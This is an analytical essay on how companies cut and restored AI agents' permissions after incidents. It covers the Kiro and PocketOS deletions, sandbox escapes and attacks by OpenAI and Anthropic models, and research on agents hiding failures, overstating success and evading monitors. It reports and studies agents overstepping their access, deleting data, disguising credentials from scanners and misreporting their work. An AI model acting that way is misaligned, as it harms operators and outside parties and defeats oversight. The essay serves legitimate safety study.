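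Hiding an illness can do more harm than not reporting an altitude error, because a pilot who avoids treatment may become more ill. In 2015 a Germanwings co-pilot who had hidden his illness from his employer deliberately crashed an airliner, killing all 150 people on board. Such cases are extremely rare. Most pilots with depression are no danger to anyone, and they are also the most likely to benefit from early treatment.

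In 2010 the FAA began to certify some pilots who were taking one of four antidepressants, and gave pilots six months to disclose past depression or use of those drugs without civil enforcement. To be certified, pilots had to have been treated successfully for at least 12 months. A pilot who had only just started treatment could therefore disclose it without punishment but still faced a year on the ground, which was most of what she stood to lose.

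The FAA has since cut the waiting period to three months. If the chance of discovery is one in ten, a self-interested pilot would accept three months on the ground only if being discovered would make her lose more than 900 days of flying. Under the old 12-month wait, she would have had to expect to lose more than ten years. The shorter wait is a much better offer than the amnesty was, but it may still not persuade a pilot who expects to lose her pay or wait longer for the paperwork.

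In 2024 the FAA also let its medical examiners certify some applicants with uncomplicated anxiety or depression who no longer take medication, without first sending the case to the agency. That year, an FAA advisory committee on pilots' mental health made 24 recommendations, including a non-punitive way to disclose mental health problems. In September 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill to make the FAA act on the committee's work. Reforms that reduce the time and pay pilots lose are the most likely to get them to see a doctor, since a pilot who isn't blamed can still be unable to afford three months without flying.

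## AI agents whose permissions were cut after incidents

Unlike a grounded pilot, an AI agent has no pay or career to lose. Cutting its permissions (the tools, data and credentials it can use, and the decisions it can make unsupervised) instead hurts the company that wanted its work. No licensing board or federal agency decides whether an agent may keep working. In four episodes between December 2025 and the end of 2026, the companies that built or used the agents mostly decided for themselves which permissions to withdraw and when to restore them. Much of what outsiders know about these decisions comes from those companies.

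### Amazon's Kiro

By default, Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, asks for authorisation before it acts. But employees of Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud-computing business, told the Financial Times that staff treated such tools as extensions of the engineers running them, with the same permissions. According to a repost of the newspaper's article, *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, the engineer in the December case had broader permissions than expected, and the change didn't require the usual approval from a second person.

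In mid-December 2025 an engineer let Kiro, AWS's AI coding tool, make changes to a live system. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to delete and recreate a customer-facing system* reports that the agent deleted and rebuilt the environment, which caused a 13-hour outage. AWS wrote an internal report on the cause but didn't publish it. The public found out in February 2026, when the Financial Times reported the incident, citing four unnamed people, according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*.

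Amazon disputed the story's account of the cause, attributing the interruption to "user error", a misconfigured role, and said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual action. It added that the event had affected one service, which customers use to track their spending, in one of its 39 regions, and that no customer had asked about it. The newspaper also described a second outage involving an AI tool. Amazon said that outage had not affected any customer-facing AWS service.

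Despite their different tones, both accounts describe an engineer who had too much access and an agent that could use all of it. They differ on whether the agent's choice to delete the environment mattered. Amazon told reporters it was a coincidence that AI tools were involved.

Amazon doesn't appear to have taken Kiro away from its engineers. It told reporters it had added "numerous safeguards". *Amazon Says Access-Control Failures, Not AI Autonomy, Behind AWS AI-Linked Outages*, from the news aggregator Particle.news, lists these as mandatory reviews and training. Neither Amazon nor the press has said how soon after the outage they took effect. The mandatory reviews are aimed at engineers, but they also limit what the agent can do alone, because an agent that works with its operator's permissions now has to wait for the reviewer too.

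The dispute resumed in March 2026, after outages on Amazon's shopping site. The Financial Times reported that junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior colleague to approve AI-assisted changes. Amazon disputed the paper's account and said that only one of the incidents had involved AI tools. Senior review is a sensible response if the reviewer has time to read the change. A senior engineer who approves 60 changes in an eight-hour day has at most eight minutes for each, even with no other work to do.

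### PocketOS and the token

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. In April 2026 it was using Cursor, a coding agent, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system where developers test changes without affecting customers.

The agent's job covered only the staging environment. When it ran into a mismatched credential, it used an API token (a password for software) that it had found. The token gave it blanket access to PocketOS's account at Railway, the company hosting the data. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that a single call to Railway then deleted the live database and the backups stored with it in nine seconds. Railway's system required no confirmation, much as the medication cabinet in Nashville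 released vecuronium to RaDonda Vaught without a pharmacist's approval.

Crane published his account the next day. Among later reports, Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* and AI Incident Database's *PocketOS* date the deletion to 24 April, while ThreatCluster's *AI Agent Deletes PocketOS Database in Seconds Due to Misconfigured API Token* dates it to 25 April. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated summary, gives the length of the outage as 30 hours. That figure may come from the "30-hour timeline" in Crane's subtitle, which may not match the length of the outage.

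PocketOS first had to rely on a three-month-old backup. Railway later recovered the lost data from off-site copies, according to Particle.news' *Claude-Powered Agent Wipes PocketOS Production Database and Backups*, and ThreatCluster reports that Railway patched its API to prevent a repeat. Crane blamed Cursor and Railway as well as the agent. There is no public record of which permissions PocketOS itself took away, or whether the agent ever got them back. The only restriction on record was Railway's patch, which applied to everyone who used the API.

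Nobody could have cut the agent's permissions fast enough to save PocketOS's database. Suspending a surgeon on the day of a bad operation protects later patients, but an agent can do all its damage before anyone reads the first alert. Only limits already in place, such as a token that worked only in staging, would have helped.

### OpenAI's long-running model

In May 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, an old problem in geometry. The model could work on its own for very long periods. OpenAI let its staff use it on a limited scale, with monitoring, in sandboxes, which are computing environments meant to isolate an agent from everything else.

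OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a test in which the model had to improve on a public benchmark for training a small language model in as few steps as possible. It was told to post the results only on Slack, the company's internal messaging service, but under the benchmark's rules, results had to be submitted publicly on GitHub. The model followed the benchmark's rules, spending about an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox and then publishing its result. In another case it tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem, and disguised a credential so that a security scanner wouldn't recognise it.

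Because OpenAI was watching, it noticed and quickly closed the GitHub submission. But other participants had already seen the method, and several record-setting entries cite it, so cutting the model's access could not undo the method's spread.

OpenAI then paused all internal use of the model. Its post gives neither the date of the pause nor its length, so it's impossible to tell how quickly it acted. Before restoring access, it did the following:

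- It built new tests from the failures it had seen.
- It trained the model further, partly because its models had become worse at remembering instructions during long runs.
- It added a monitor that reads the whole sequence of actions and can pause a session until the user has looked at it.
- It made it easier for users to inspect what a long session had done.

The monitor fills a gap left by most controls on agents, which check one action at a time. Each step in the scanner case could have looked acceptable by itself. The monitor works somewhat like a proctor in the operating room who has authority to stop the surgeon.

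OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. OpenAI had restored limited access several weeks before the 20 July post and had seen no serious circumvention since.

This is reasonable evidence for a limited return, but it has weaknesses. A monitor that developers built after studying particular failures should do well on those failures. OpenAI acknowledges that the model doesn't always repeat its behaviour in a replay. In one of the cases the monitor missed, the model issued a command to stop every process it had permission to stop on its machine, but the command timed out and did nothing. If OpenAI rated the case as minor for that reason, the rating depended on luck and shows severity bias. OpenAI may have had a better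 reason, perhaps that the command could have affected only one machine.

### The pauses of summer and autumn

Those incidents involved one model. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that in July 2026 OpenAI's agents also broke out of a test environment and attacked five services, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. OpenAI had switched off the agents' usual safety guardrails for the test.

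The cuts that followed also applied to models in training. In reinforcement learning, a company gives a model tasks and rewards it for succeeding. The model runs code or uses a browser for many of these tasks, so it is already an agent with permissions during training, sometimes with less supervision than a customer's agent.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company immediately stopped its frontier models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon reopened a narrower, more secure way to run code, then decided workload by workload what could resume. Safety and alignment work moved to the new, more secure environments first. OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned run was still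 on hold on 18 August. (That run started on 28 August.)

OpenAI also now aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring detecting something worrying. For the most serious alerts, staff then have another 30 minutes to establish conclusively that the alarm is false, and if they can't, they are supposed to pause the activity. Pausing when in doubt is right for a precautionary restriction, but the two periods add up to an hour, and deleting PocketOS's database took about nine seconds. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the activity it watches.

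On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three cybersecurity evaluations. On 4 August Britain's AI Security Institute reported that another Claude model, Mythos 5, had taken unauthorised actions online during the institute's own tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the models were running without their usual cyber safeguards so that testers could see what the models were capable of.

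Anthropic paused outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models, briefly paused its own, and stopped its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. It added a classifier to the evaluations, a program that detects attempts to escape the test environment, blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. That is fast enough to stop a nine-second mistake, but a tool that has to assess each action immediately is more likely to miss a plan made up of harmless-looking steps. Each of the two companies' methods can catch problems that the other misses.

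By 31 August both kinds of evaluation were running again, and outside testers had to commit to new practices, such as checking before each evaluation that the sandbox was sealed. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that most reinforcement learning had also resumed. Some high-risk environments stayed closed until someone could review them by hand or Anthropic had updated the classifier.

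OpenAI's fixes failed after about a month, when a model in training exploited a network misconfiguration and reached an outside chatbot on 20 September. OpenAI paused frontier training again until 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI now trains its frontier models on a stored copy of parts of the web, without live internet access.

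Accounts differ on when that restriction began. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* presents it as a new step in October. But according to an OpenAI statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), the September model was already in an offline environment when it found a way out. The most likely explanation is that the environment was not completely offline. Business Standard reports that after July OpenAI had kept some connections for logging, metrics and authentication, and that its testing agents later found weaknesses in almost all of those services.

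On 9 October Anthropic also restricted live internet access across its internal evaluations, after finding more cases of Claude models getting around restrictions or exploiting flaws on real websites, including some belonging to US government bodies. The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* reports Anthropic's view that these cases had minimal real-world effects.

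At the end of November, Anthropic also postponed training its next generation of models from November to January. The headline of HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* (2026) calls this a delayed release, but the text says the delay applies to pre-training, the first stage of building a model. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said no incident had prompted it. If so, the delay isn't a downgrade of any agent, since the model doesn't exist yet.

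| What the company stopped | When | Position by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: frontier models using code or internet tools in research | July | Workloads reopened one at a time, under stricter isolation |
| OpenAI: reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Summer, for two weeks | Resumed |
| OpenAI: frontier training and internal use | 20 September | Resumed 1 October, with training kept off the live internet |
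| Anthropic: cyber evaluations of unreleased models | After the July incidents | Resumed by 31 August |
| Anthropic: riskier reinforcement-learning environments | Several weeks in the summer | Most resumed by 31 August; some still closed then |
| Anthropic: live internet in internal evaluations | 9 October | No announced return |

The companies restored most of these permissions based on their own evidence. OpenAI says it will keep frontier training offline until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", and Anthropic similarly says it must first establish that its safeguards and monitoring are reliable. But OpenAI hasn't said what the better safeguards would look like, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, whereas a suspended pilot knows which test she has to pass.

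METR and Redwood Research, two outside organisations that study AI risks, reviewed OpenAI's internal systems earlier in 2026. They found several new weaknesses, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the two organisations had not verified the fixes.

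### From one credential to a whole model

A company can restrict an agent's permissions in smaller increments than a hospital can restrict a surgeon's, and the four episodes included most of the possible levels of restriction.

| Level | Example | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| One action or session | Anthropic's classifier blocks an action and ends the task; OpenAI's monitor pauses a session | Every other session |
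| A credential | PocketOS's all-purpose token was the obvious thing to narrow | Other credentials within the agent's reach |
| A tool | OpenAI and Anthropic remove live internet access | Indirect routes to the same place |
| A class of task | Anthropic stops cyber evaluations; Amazon reportedly requires senior review of AI-assisted changes | The same behaviour in other kinds of work |
| A deployment | OpenAI stops all internal use of its long-running model | The same model wherever else it runs |
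| Whole models | OpenAI pauses training and internal use of its frontier models | Whatever in their training caused the behaviour |

Cutting permissions narrowly preserves more useful work, but it requires knowing what caused the incident. If the token was PocketOS's only problem, replacing it would have been enough, and banning coding agents would have needlessly lost the useful work they do. OpenAI didn't know in July how many other routes out of its research systems there were, so it was right to stop everything that could run code and then reopen workloads separately.

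The September escape shows how withdrawing a single permission can fail. OpenAI had withdrawn the tool for live internet access, but services unrelated to browsing still had outside connections. Removing a surgeon's privilege to operate on the spine works because she has no other way to perform the surgery at that hospital. Computer systems often do have other routes to the same capability, so a company needs to test whether an agent can still do what the withdrawn permission allowed.

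In February, Anthropic noticed that a model in training, Mythos Preview, was learning to earn rewards without properly doing its tasks. It discarded three days of training and continued from a saved version that had not yet learned the habit. Medicine and aviation have no counterpart to this, because a surgeon or pilot cannot be restored to an earlier state.

### Every copy has the same weights

A model's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. When a company runs a thousand agents on the same model, they all use the same weights and differ only in what they have received since starting, such as instructions, earlier messages, tools and credentials.

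Suspending one copy of an AI agent after an error does much less than suspending one nurse, because the other copies have the same weights and permissions, while other nurses may be better or worse than the one suspended. If a company gives its agents 50,000 tasks a day and they go around a restriction in one task out of 10,000, it should expect about five such cases a day. If it shuts down the five copies responsible, it should still expect about five cases the next day. Any cut in permissions therefore has to apply to every copy doing that kind of work.

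Stopping a single copy is still worthwhile when that copy is currently doing harm, and it can help when the fault lies in that copy's session. OpenAI found that its models retained instructions less well on long runs, so a copy that has been working for days may be less reliable than one that started this morning. But a replacement will probably deteriorate in the same way, so limiting the length of every run would be a better remedy.

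Copies of an AI agent share the same weights, which makes their competence much easier to judge than a person's. A hospital may need years to learn whether a nurse misreads labels more often than her colleagues, but a company can combine the records of all its copies and measure a fairly rare failure within days, provided it detects the failures. Combined records can mislead if the work varies, because 50,000 routine edits are weak evidence of what the agent would do with a token for the live database. Shared weights also concentrate the risk. If a misleading instruction reaches every copy at once, they may all make the same mistake, whereas a ward full of nurses would probably include someone who found it odd. For the same reason, a second copy of the model makes a poor independent reviewer of the first.

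Retraining is the remedy that reaches every copy of a model, but it also makes the model's past record less reliable as evidence. Bawa-Garba's years of safe work counted in her favour because she was the same doctor throughout. When OpenAI retrained its long-running model, it changed the weights, so the model's earlier failures and successes both became weaker guides to what it would do next.

Withdrawing a whole model may not be enough either, because the next one may learn from the same material. Anthropic tested this by training a model on 80 real environments that it knew or believed a model could cheat. In simulations, the resulting model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other systems to score well. Neither the same model before that training nor several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved to the same degree. Anthropic doesn't claim that flawed environments are the only cause,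 but if they are an important one, retiring a misbehaving model while keeping its training environments leaves that cause in place. Anthropic had frozen changes to its environments for about a month in April, flagged more than 10 per cent of those in use, and readmitted them only after repairs. It later found that human reviewers had dismissed some of the automated warnings as false alarms.

### "User error" and the choice of remedy

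Amazon's label implied that if a user misconfigured a role, the company should correct the role, train the user and have someone check the next change. These are good remedies, and Amazon's argument for them has some force, since an engineer with the same access could have deleted the environment by hand. Amazon also said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. To show that the tools are as safe, it would need to compare outages per thousand changes with and without them, for changes of similar difficulty.

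The label doesn't settle whether the agent's own conduct contributed to the outage. Reason's substitution test would compare Kiro with a competent engineer who had the same access and instructions. Most engineers asked to fix a live system wouldn't begin by deleting it, and if this one would have chosen a less destructive fix, Kiro's conduct contributed to the outage along with the misconfigured role. That is a reason to make Kiro ask before it deletes anything, whoever is operating it, though it doesn't make Kiro blameworthy in any useful sense.

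Anthropic's explanation of the three incidents changed over the summer, and its remedies expanded. Reuters reports that on 30 July the company attributed them to a misconfiguration in a third party's evaluation environment, which suggested sealing the environment. By 31 August it described a failure of operational security and two faults in the models, which it called motivated reasoning and recklessness, so it also began looking for what in training had produced those faults. In a later assessment, Anthropic conceded that its pre-release checks had not indicated misalignment this severe, and said it had added a test with a misconfigured task that has no legitimate solution.

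The broader explanation is more convincing, mainly because of the British case. The AI Security Institute had given Mythos 5 internet access on purpose, so an accidental connection can't explain what the model did with it. Human mistakes still mattered in the three earlier incidents. The models were told they had no internet access when they did, and in one case the fictional target had the same name as a real website. Anthropic now asks testers to tell a model not to use the internet, rather than that it has no access.

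The evidence doesn't yet support the word "recklessness", at least in the just-culture sense of consciously disregarding a risk. Anthropic says it hasn't established how far the models had determined that the systems were real, or whether they knowingly disregarded the signs. Vaught's reviewers faced much the same question about the vial. Unlike them, Anthropic can investigate it by running the same model through the same situation many times, changing one detail, and seeing whether the behaviour changes. Anthropic paused the evaluations before it had an answer, and it had no reason to wait for one.

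Dekker's question about who draws the line applies here too. Amazon sells Kiro, so it gains if people blame the user. Some of Crane's customers lost their bookings, so he gains if they blame his suppliers. Both could be right, but there is reason to want a second opinion, as a nurse would if her employer had built the dispensing cabinet and also decided whether it was at fault.

A confirmation step before a deletion stops a tired engineer as well as an agent, and a token with narrow permissions limits the damage from either, so a company can add both on the first day without settling whose error it was. But retraining a model or repairing its training environments takes weeks and a lot of computing power, and a company is unlikely to pay for that while it maintains that the AI's involvement was a coincidence.

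## Whether AI agents and their developers report errors when reports are costly

A company can cut an agent's permissions only once it knows something went wrong. It may find out from the model, the person using the agent, the company that deployed it or the developer that trained it, and each has something different to lose by reporting. The user may have to admit giving the agent too much access, as Amazon implied its engineer had done when it blamed "user error". The company that deployed the agent risks losing its customers' trust. The developer risks lawsuits, a pause in training and losing ground to competitors. All three can weigh these losses against the chance that somebody will discover the error anyway, as pilots do.

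What a model loses by reporting an error is much less clear. It has no salary or licence, and nobody has shown that a model values its permissions the way a pilot values her certificate. Training is the closest equivalent to punishment, but it can make a behaviour rarer without the model fearing anything.

### How training can discourage a report

Reinforcement learning makes whatever appeared in a model's higher-scoring attempts more likely. Suppose a model tries a puzzle eight times and solves it three times. A solution scores 1 and a failure scores 0, so the average score is 0.375. Under one common method, each attempt's credit is its score minus the average, so a success gets +0.625 and a failure gets −0.375. If two of the failures end with "I couldn't find a solution", that sentence gets the same negative credit as the rest of the attempt, even though it was the most useful part.

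The three failed attempts that end without an admission also get −0.375, so the scoring isn't harsher on failed attempts that include one. But successful attempts also end without an admission, and that ending then earns positive credit, which an admission of failure rarely does. Training could therefore push a model towards not admitting failure, even though nobody scored its honesty.

### Twenty retrainings of one model

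*When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (Feng, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens to such admissions. In its main task, Countdown, the model must combine four numbers, using each once, to reach a target. Given 2, 3, 5 and 8 and a target of 33, it could answer 5 × (8 − 2) + 3. A program can check the answer exactly, so there is no dispute about whether the model failed.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model, on examples that included admissions of failure. They then gave it 300 steps of reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers, and repeated this 20 times with different random seeds. The resulting models solved similar shares of the puzzles, from 0.340 to 0.490, but the share of failures they admitted ranged from 0.257 to 0.903. The standard deviation of admission rates was 3.9 times that of solve rates. When the models didn't admit a failure, they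 either stopped without comment or falsely claimed success. False claims of success made up 9 to 28 per cent of all failures, depending on the run.

Tiny differences in computation were enough to change the result. When the researchers kept the seed and data fixed and only divided the same calculations into different batches, which changes nothing except rounding, admission rates ran from 0.186 to 0.848. They also saved a half-trained model and continued its training ten times, changing only the random sampling. Those ten models admitted between 0.112 and 0.880 of their failures. (This was the widest of eight such tests, and the typical spread was much smaller.)

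Ten of the 20 trained models admitted their failures more often than the starting model did, and ten did so less often, so the training didn't consistently teach models to hide failures. Feng and colleagues think the reward left this behaviour loosely constrained, and a test with a meaningless phrase supports them. They trained models to write "Thanks for the question" with no rule for when to do so, and after reinforcement learning its frequency ranged from 0 to 0.90. When a marker in the prompt determined whether to include the phrase, 19 of 20 models followed the rule perfectly at the end of training.

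### A protected report for a model

The negative credit still counted against the admission in all 517 groups of attempts where the researchers could check. So they shielded the text of the admission from that credit, which made it close to a protected report. In a pilot with three matched pairs of training runs, this raised the admission rate by 0.19 on average. Follow-ups with 15, 20 and 20 pairs found no reliable increase, and none established that the shield made runs more alike. Removing the negative credit from failures altogether did not make runs more alike either, and it lowered the solve rate by about 6 percentage points.

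Aviation's practice of protecting pilots who report errors may do little for AI models. It helps pilots who have a reason to keep quiet, but a model's silence may have some other cause. In one experiment, telling the model that a checker had found its answer wrong did not make it admit errors more consistently, but inserting the blank line that came before admissions in its training examples did. A lack of evidence of failure therefore doesn't seem to have been the main obstacle, though the experiment can't show what a silent model had recognised.

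Anchoring worked better. It penalises the model for drifting from its starting behaviour on attempts that fail but are correctly formatted. Across 20 pairs of runs, it cut the standard deviation of admission rates from 0.189 to 0.089 and lowered solve rates by about 6 percentage points. Part of the improvement came from slower learning, but anchored models' admission rates still varied 36 per cent less than those of unanchored models that solved about as many puzzles. On a second task, finding the shortest path, anchoring lowered the solve rate by about 8 points. With a larger model of 7 billion weights, it raised the average admission rate from 0.32 to 0.80 and the solve rate by about 7 points. The researchers don't conclude that anchoring stops lowering solve rates in larger models, since they tried only one model of that size on one task. Anchoring also preserves the starting model's habits,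 so it's only worth using on a model that already admits its failures.

An alternative is to reward admissions directly, which worked while the model still made some. In a coding test where the model had stopped making them, there were no admissions to reward.

These results come from fairly small models (the largest had 32 billion weights) solving puzzles, so they don't show how often deployed agents behave this way. The instability also isn't universal, since smaller tests with Gemma and Phi models showed less spread. But the results do suggest that retraining carries a risk when used as a remedy. When OpenAI retrained its long-running model after the sandbox incidents, it could have made the model report failure more or less often, without any change in ability that would have revealed this.

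### What agents tell the people they work for

In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) sampled 435 reports that coding agents in real use had written for developers, and compared each with the record of the agent's work. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of the reports (37.24 per cent). Among reports that users had challenged, the most common fault by far was overstated success. One agent said that its change would create the missing database tables before anything tried to read them. The user restarted the server and got the same errors, because the new code discarded every command it was supposed to run.

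Most unreported errors may be ones the agent didn't notice rather than ones it concealed. In *FeatureArc* (2026), a test in which coding agents build software in stages, the agent never noticed the earlier error in 94.9 per cent of the stages that followed a failure. Whether agents notice an error also depends on what kind it is. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026), agents treated an explicit error message as a problem in 91.3 per cent of trials, but a plausible wrong value in only 58.8 per cent.

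Agents also miss visible errors. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), models that wrongly approved a faulty proof had restated the faulty step correctly without mentioning the change. RaDonda Vaught seems to have made a similar mistake when she took the wrong vial for the right one. According to *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026), a model is more likely to identify and reject a wrong claim when it is presented as someone else's than when the same words appear in the model's own reasoning.

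Other cases look more deliberate. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) describes agents that hid problems, such as a failed download, from users who had never encouraged them to deceive. In one transcript from *Trilemma* (2026), an agent acting for an employee called Alice posted a false statement about her experience. It then considered editing the message, but left it up after reasoning that the lie harmed nobody and served Alice. A single transcript shows only that this can happen, and how often it happens probably depends on the model. In *Unfinished-Bench* (2026), Gemma 4 26B falsely reported that it had followed the rules after 12 of its 20 violations, while Qwen 3.8 27B did so after none of its 10.

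Asking AI agents for a report can greatly increase how often they disclose cheating. In *Truthgate*, Ghosh (2026) gave three Claude models programming tasks with tests that no correct program could pass, so any pass was a cheat. Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 mentioned none of their 52 cheats while working, but they mostly wrote no visible text during the task, which makes their silence weaker evidence of concealment. When Ghosh asked for a final report, the models admitted all 55 cheats in the experiment, including three by Haiku 5.5.

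Yang and colleagues' agents did write reports, and more than a third of those contained an unfaithful claim. The most likely reason for the difference is that a model that has just written a special case to fool a test can see that it did so, whereas an agent that wrongly concludes it has fixed a database will report that the database is fixed. Asking for a report reveals deliberate workarounds much better than errors the agent hasn't noticed.

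An agent also needs the opportunity to report. In *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026) gave small models access to test databases with a limit of 15 turns. At least a fifth of the trials in which a model did damage ended without a usable report, usually because the agent had no turns left. A company could easily fix that by reserving the last turn for the report.

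Admissions can also be wrong. In a case from *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026), an operator falsely told an agent running on GPT-5.6 Sol that it had quarantined two files by mistake. The agent at first refused to release them without the vendor's confirmation, as the policy required, but gave in when the operator pressed it. If an agent accepts blame this easily, its admissions are weak evidence, so investigators also need the log of its actions.

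### When the report has consequences

Very few experiments include a warning that the agent's report will have a negative consequence. Ghosh ran a small one with Qwen3.5-4B, again on impossible tasks. In six of the 12 runs, Ghosh told the model that reporting "not done" would block a release. The model declared the work done in two runs with that warning and two without it, and disclosed the problem in all four. Six runs of a small model under pressure can't establish much, though they perhaps show that the pressure wasn't overwhelming.

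Other researchers have tried to make honest reporting easier. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (Gomez, 2026) gave eight models programming problems with faulty tests and counted how often they cheated by hard-coding answers or editing the tests. It then added a tool for reporting the fault to an independent authority, a written policy against cheating, or both.

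| What the agent had | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| Neither | 23.6% |
| Reporting tool | 15.0% |
| Written policy | 9.7% |
| Both | 5.3% |

The models solved about as many problems with both additions as with neither, so they weren't using the tool as an excuse to give up. Gomez used only nine faulty problems, and reporting had no negative consequences for the agents, so we can't use her results to predict what they would do if it did.

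Her comparison is close to what went wrong in OpenAI's July evaluation. As Gomez recounts, 198 tasks that no model had ever solved made up 22 per cent of that evaluation but 93 per cent of what the agents discussed on their improvised message board. OpenAI listed "difficult tasks without a safe exit" among the causes and proposed rewarding agents in training for identifying a broken task and stopping safely. Under that proposal, agents would also earn credit for false reports unless the grader could tell whether the task was really broken.

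Training may also work indirectly. In *Spilling the Beans* (2025), models trained to admit simple mistakes also became more likely to admit, when questioned, that they were pursuing a hidden objective. But the models had only weak incentives to hide it, so the result is limited evidence about models whose training has rewarded concealment.

### Keeping the reasoning away from the graders

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. Ghosh cites earlier work in which a monitor that read this reasoning caught 95 per cent of two kinds of cheating, while a monitor that saw only actions and outputs caught 60 per cent. Models trained too hard to avoid being flagged by the monitor learned to hide their intentions and kept cheating. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* describes a wider worry among researchers that changes in training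 could make the reasoning less informative.

OpenAI therefore aims to hide the chain of thought from the automated graders that determine rewards, while still checking it for misconduct. This keeps evidence of misconduct separate from rewards, much as NASA's reporting system withholds pilots' names from the FAA.

The two cases differ in several ways. A pilot chooses to write to NASA, while a chain of thought isn't addressed to anyone and is more like a cockpit voice recording. A pilot's report also can't normally lead to a fine or suspension, but OpenAI can pause or retrain the model because of what it reads in the reasoning. If it kept retraining until its monitor stopped raising alarms, the reasoning would affect the training after all. OpenAI also has no equivalent of NASA, since OpenAI itself holds the evidence, runs the graders and decides what happens to the model.

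The separation has also failed by accident, when graders saw the chain of thought during some of the training of recent OpenAI models. OpenAI became less concerned about these particular lapses after analyzing them, and Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agreed with its analysis. The outside review offers some reassurance, although Redwood assessed evidence that OpenAI had written up.

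Hiding the reasoning also does not protect the final report, which is what users read. Yang and colleagues warn that an automated judge may credit a claim of success without checking the records behind it. If so, training could reward the overstatements they found in real use.

### Which incidents companies make public

Some users publicise an agent's error because they are its victims. In July 2025, according to Kaya and colleagues, the founder of SaaStr reported that Replit's agent had deleted his live database during a code freeze and then wrongly told him that he couldn't restore it. Jer Crane published his account of PocketOS's loss within a day. An employee who misconfigured an agent's access has less to gain from publicity, and Amazon's December outage became public only because unnamed people spoke to a newspaper. Even a private complaint takes effort. In Yang and colleagues' cases,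 users sent an average of 4.3 further messages to deal with a challenged claim.

A company that shares an incident risks harm to itself, such as bad publicity, while everyone else gets most of the benefit. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) made this point before agents were in wide use and suggested anonymous reporting. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) argues that no voluntary scheme is likely to persuade developers to share near misses that could damage their reputations, and concludes that governments will have to require some disclosure.

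Developers did disclose serious incidents in 2026, but not always on their own initiative. Anthropic found its three breaches by reviewing old evaluations, some of them from April, and announced them itself on 30 July. But Hugging Face was the first to disclose the attack on it, on 16 July, and OpenAI says it didn't work out until 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. Gomez reports that OpenAI later concluded its monitors would have raised the alarm more than a day before the breach if they had been running on the evaluations involved.

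Anthropic looks better in this comparison, and partly deserves to, because it may have had more choice about whether to report. OpenAI could hardly have kept quiet for long, since a company that suffers a large attack will investigate it and may well trace its source. But *Deviant Machines* (2026) reports that Anthropic's first search of its records missed one of four incidents, and that OpenAI's monitors covered only 20 per cent of samples in the training runs behind two of its reported cases. OpenAI has since said that reviewing its agents' logs will take months, and it has been notifying dozens of third parties.

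A public announcement isn't much use to an organisation that doesn't know an agent got into its systems. The fairest way to compare developers would be to publish when each incident happened, when the developer discovered it and when the victim heard about it. A long delay before discovery suggests poor monitoring, but a long delay between discovery and the victim hearing about it is harder to excuse.

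Public databases can't show how often agents fail. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) contains 487 records, of which 184 (38 per cent) describe failures that happened outside a demonstration. That percentage mainly reflects who submitted the records. Researchers demonstrating or disclosing weaknesses submitted 285, and only five of those had led to a real failure.

### What the law requires, and whom it protects

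California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect a year later. The EU AI Act has separate rules for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, and for the most capable general-purpose models.

| Law | Who must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
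| RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | 72 hours |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | Generally 15 days; 10 after a death; 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Without undue delay |

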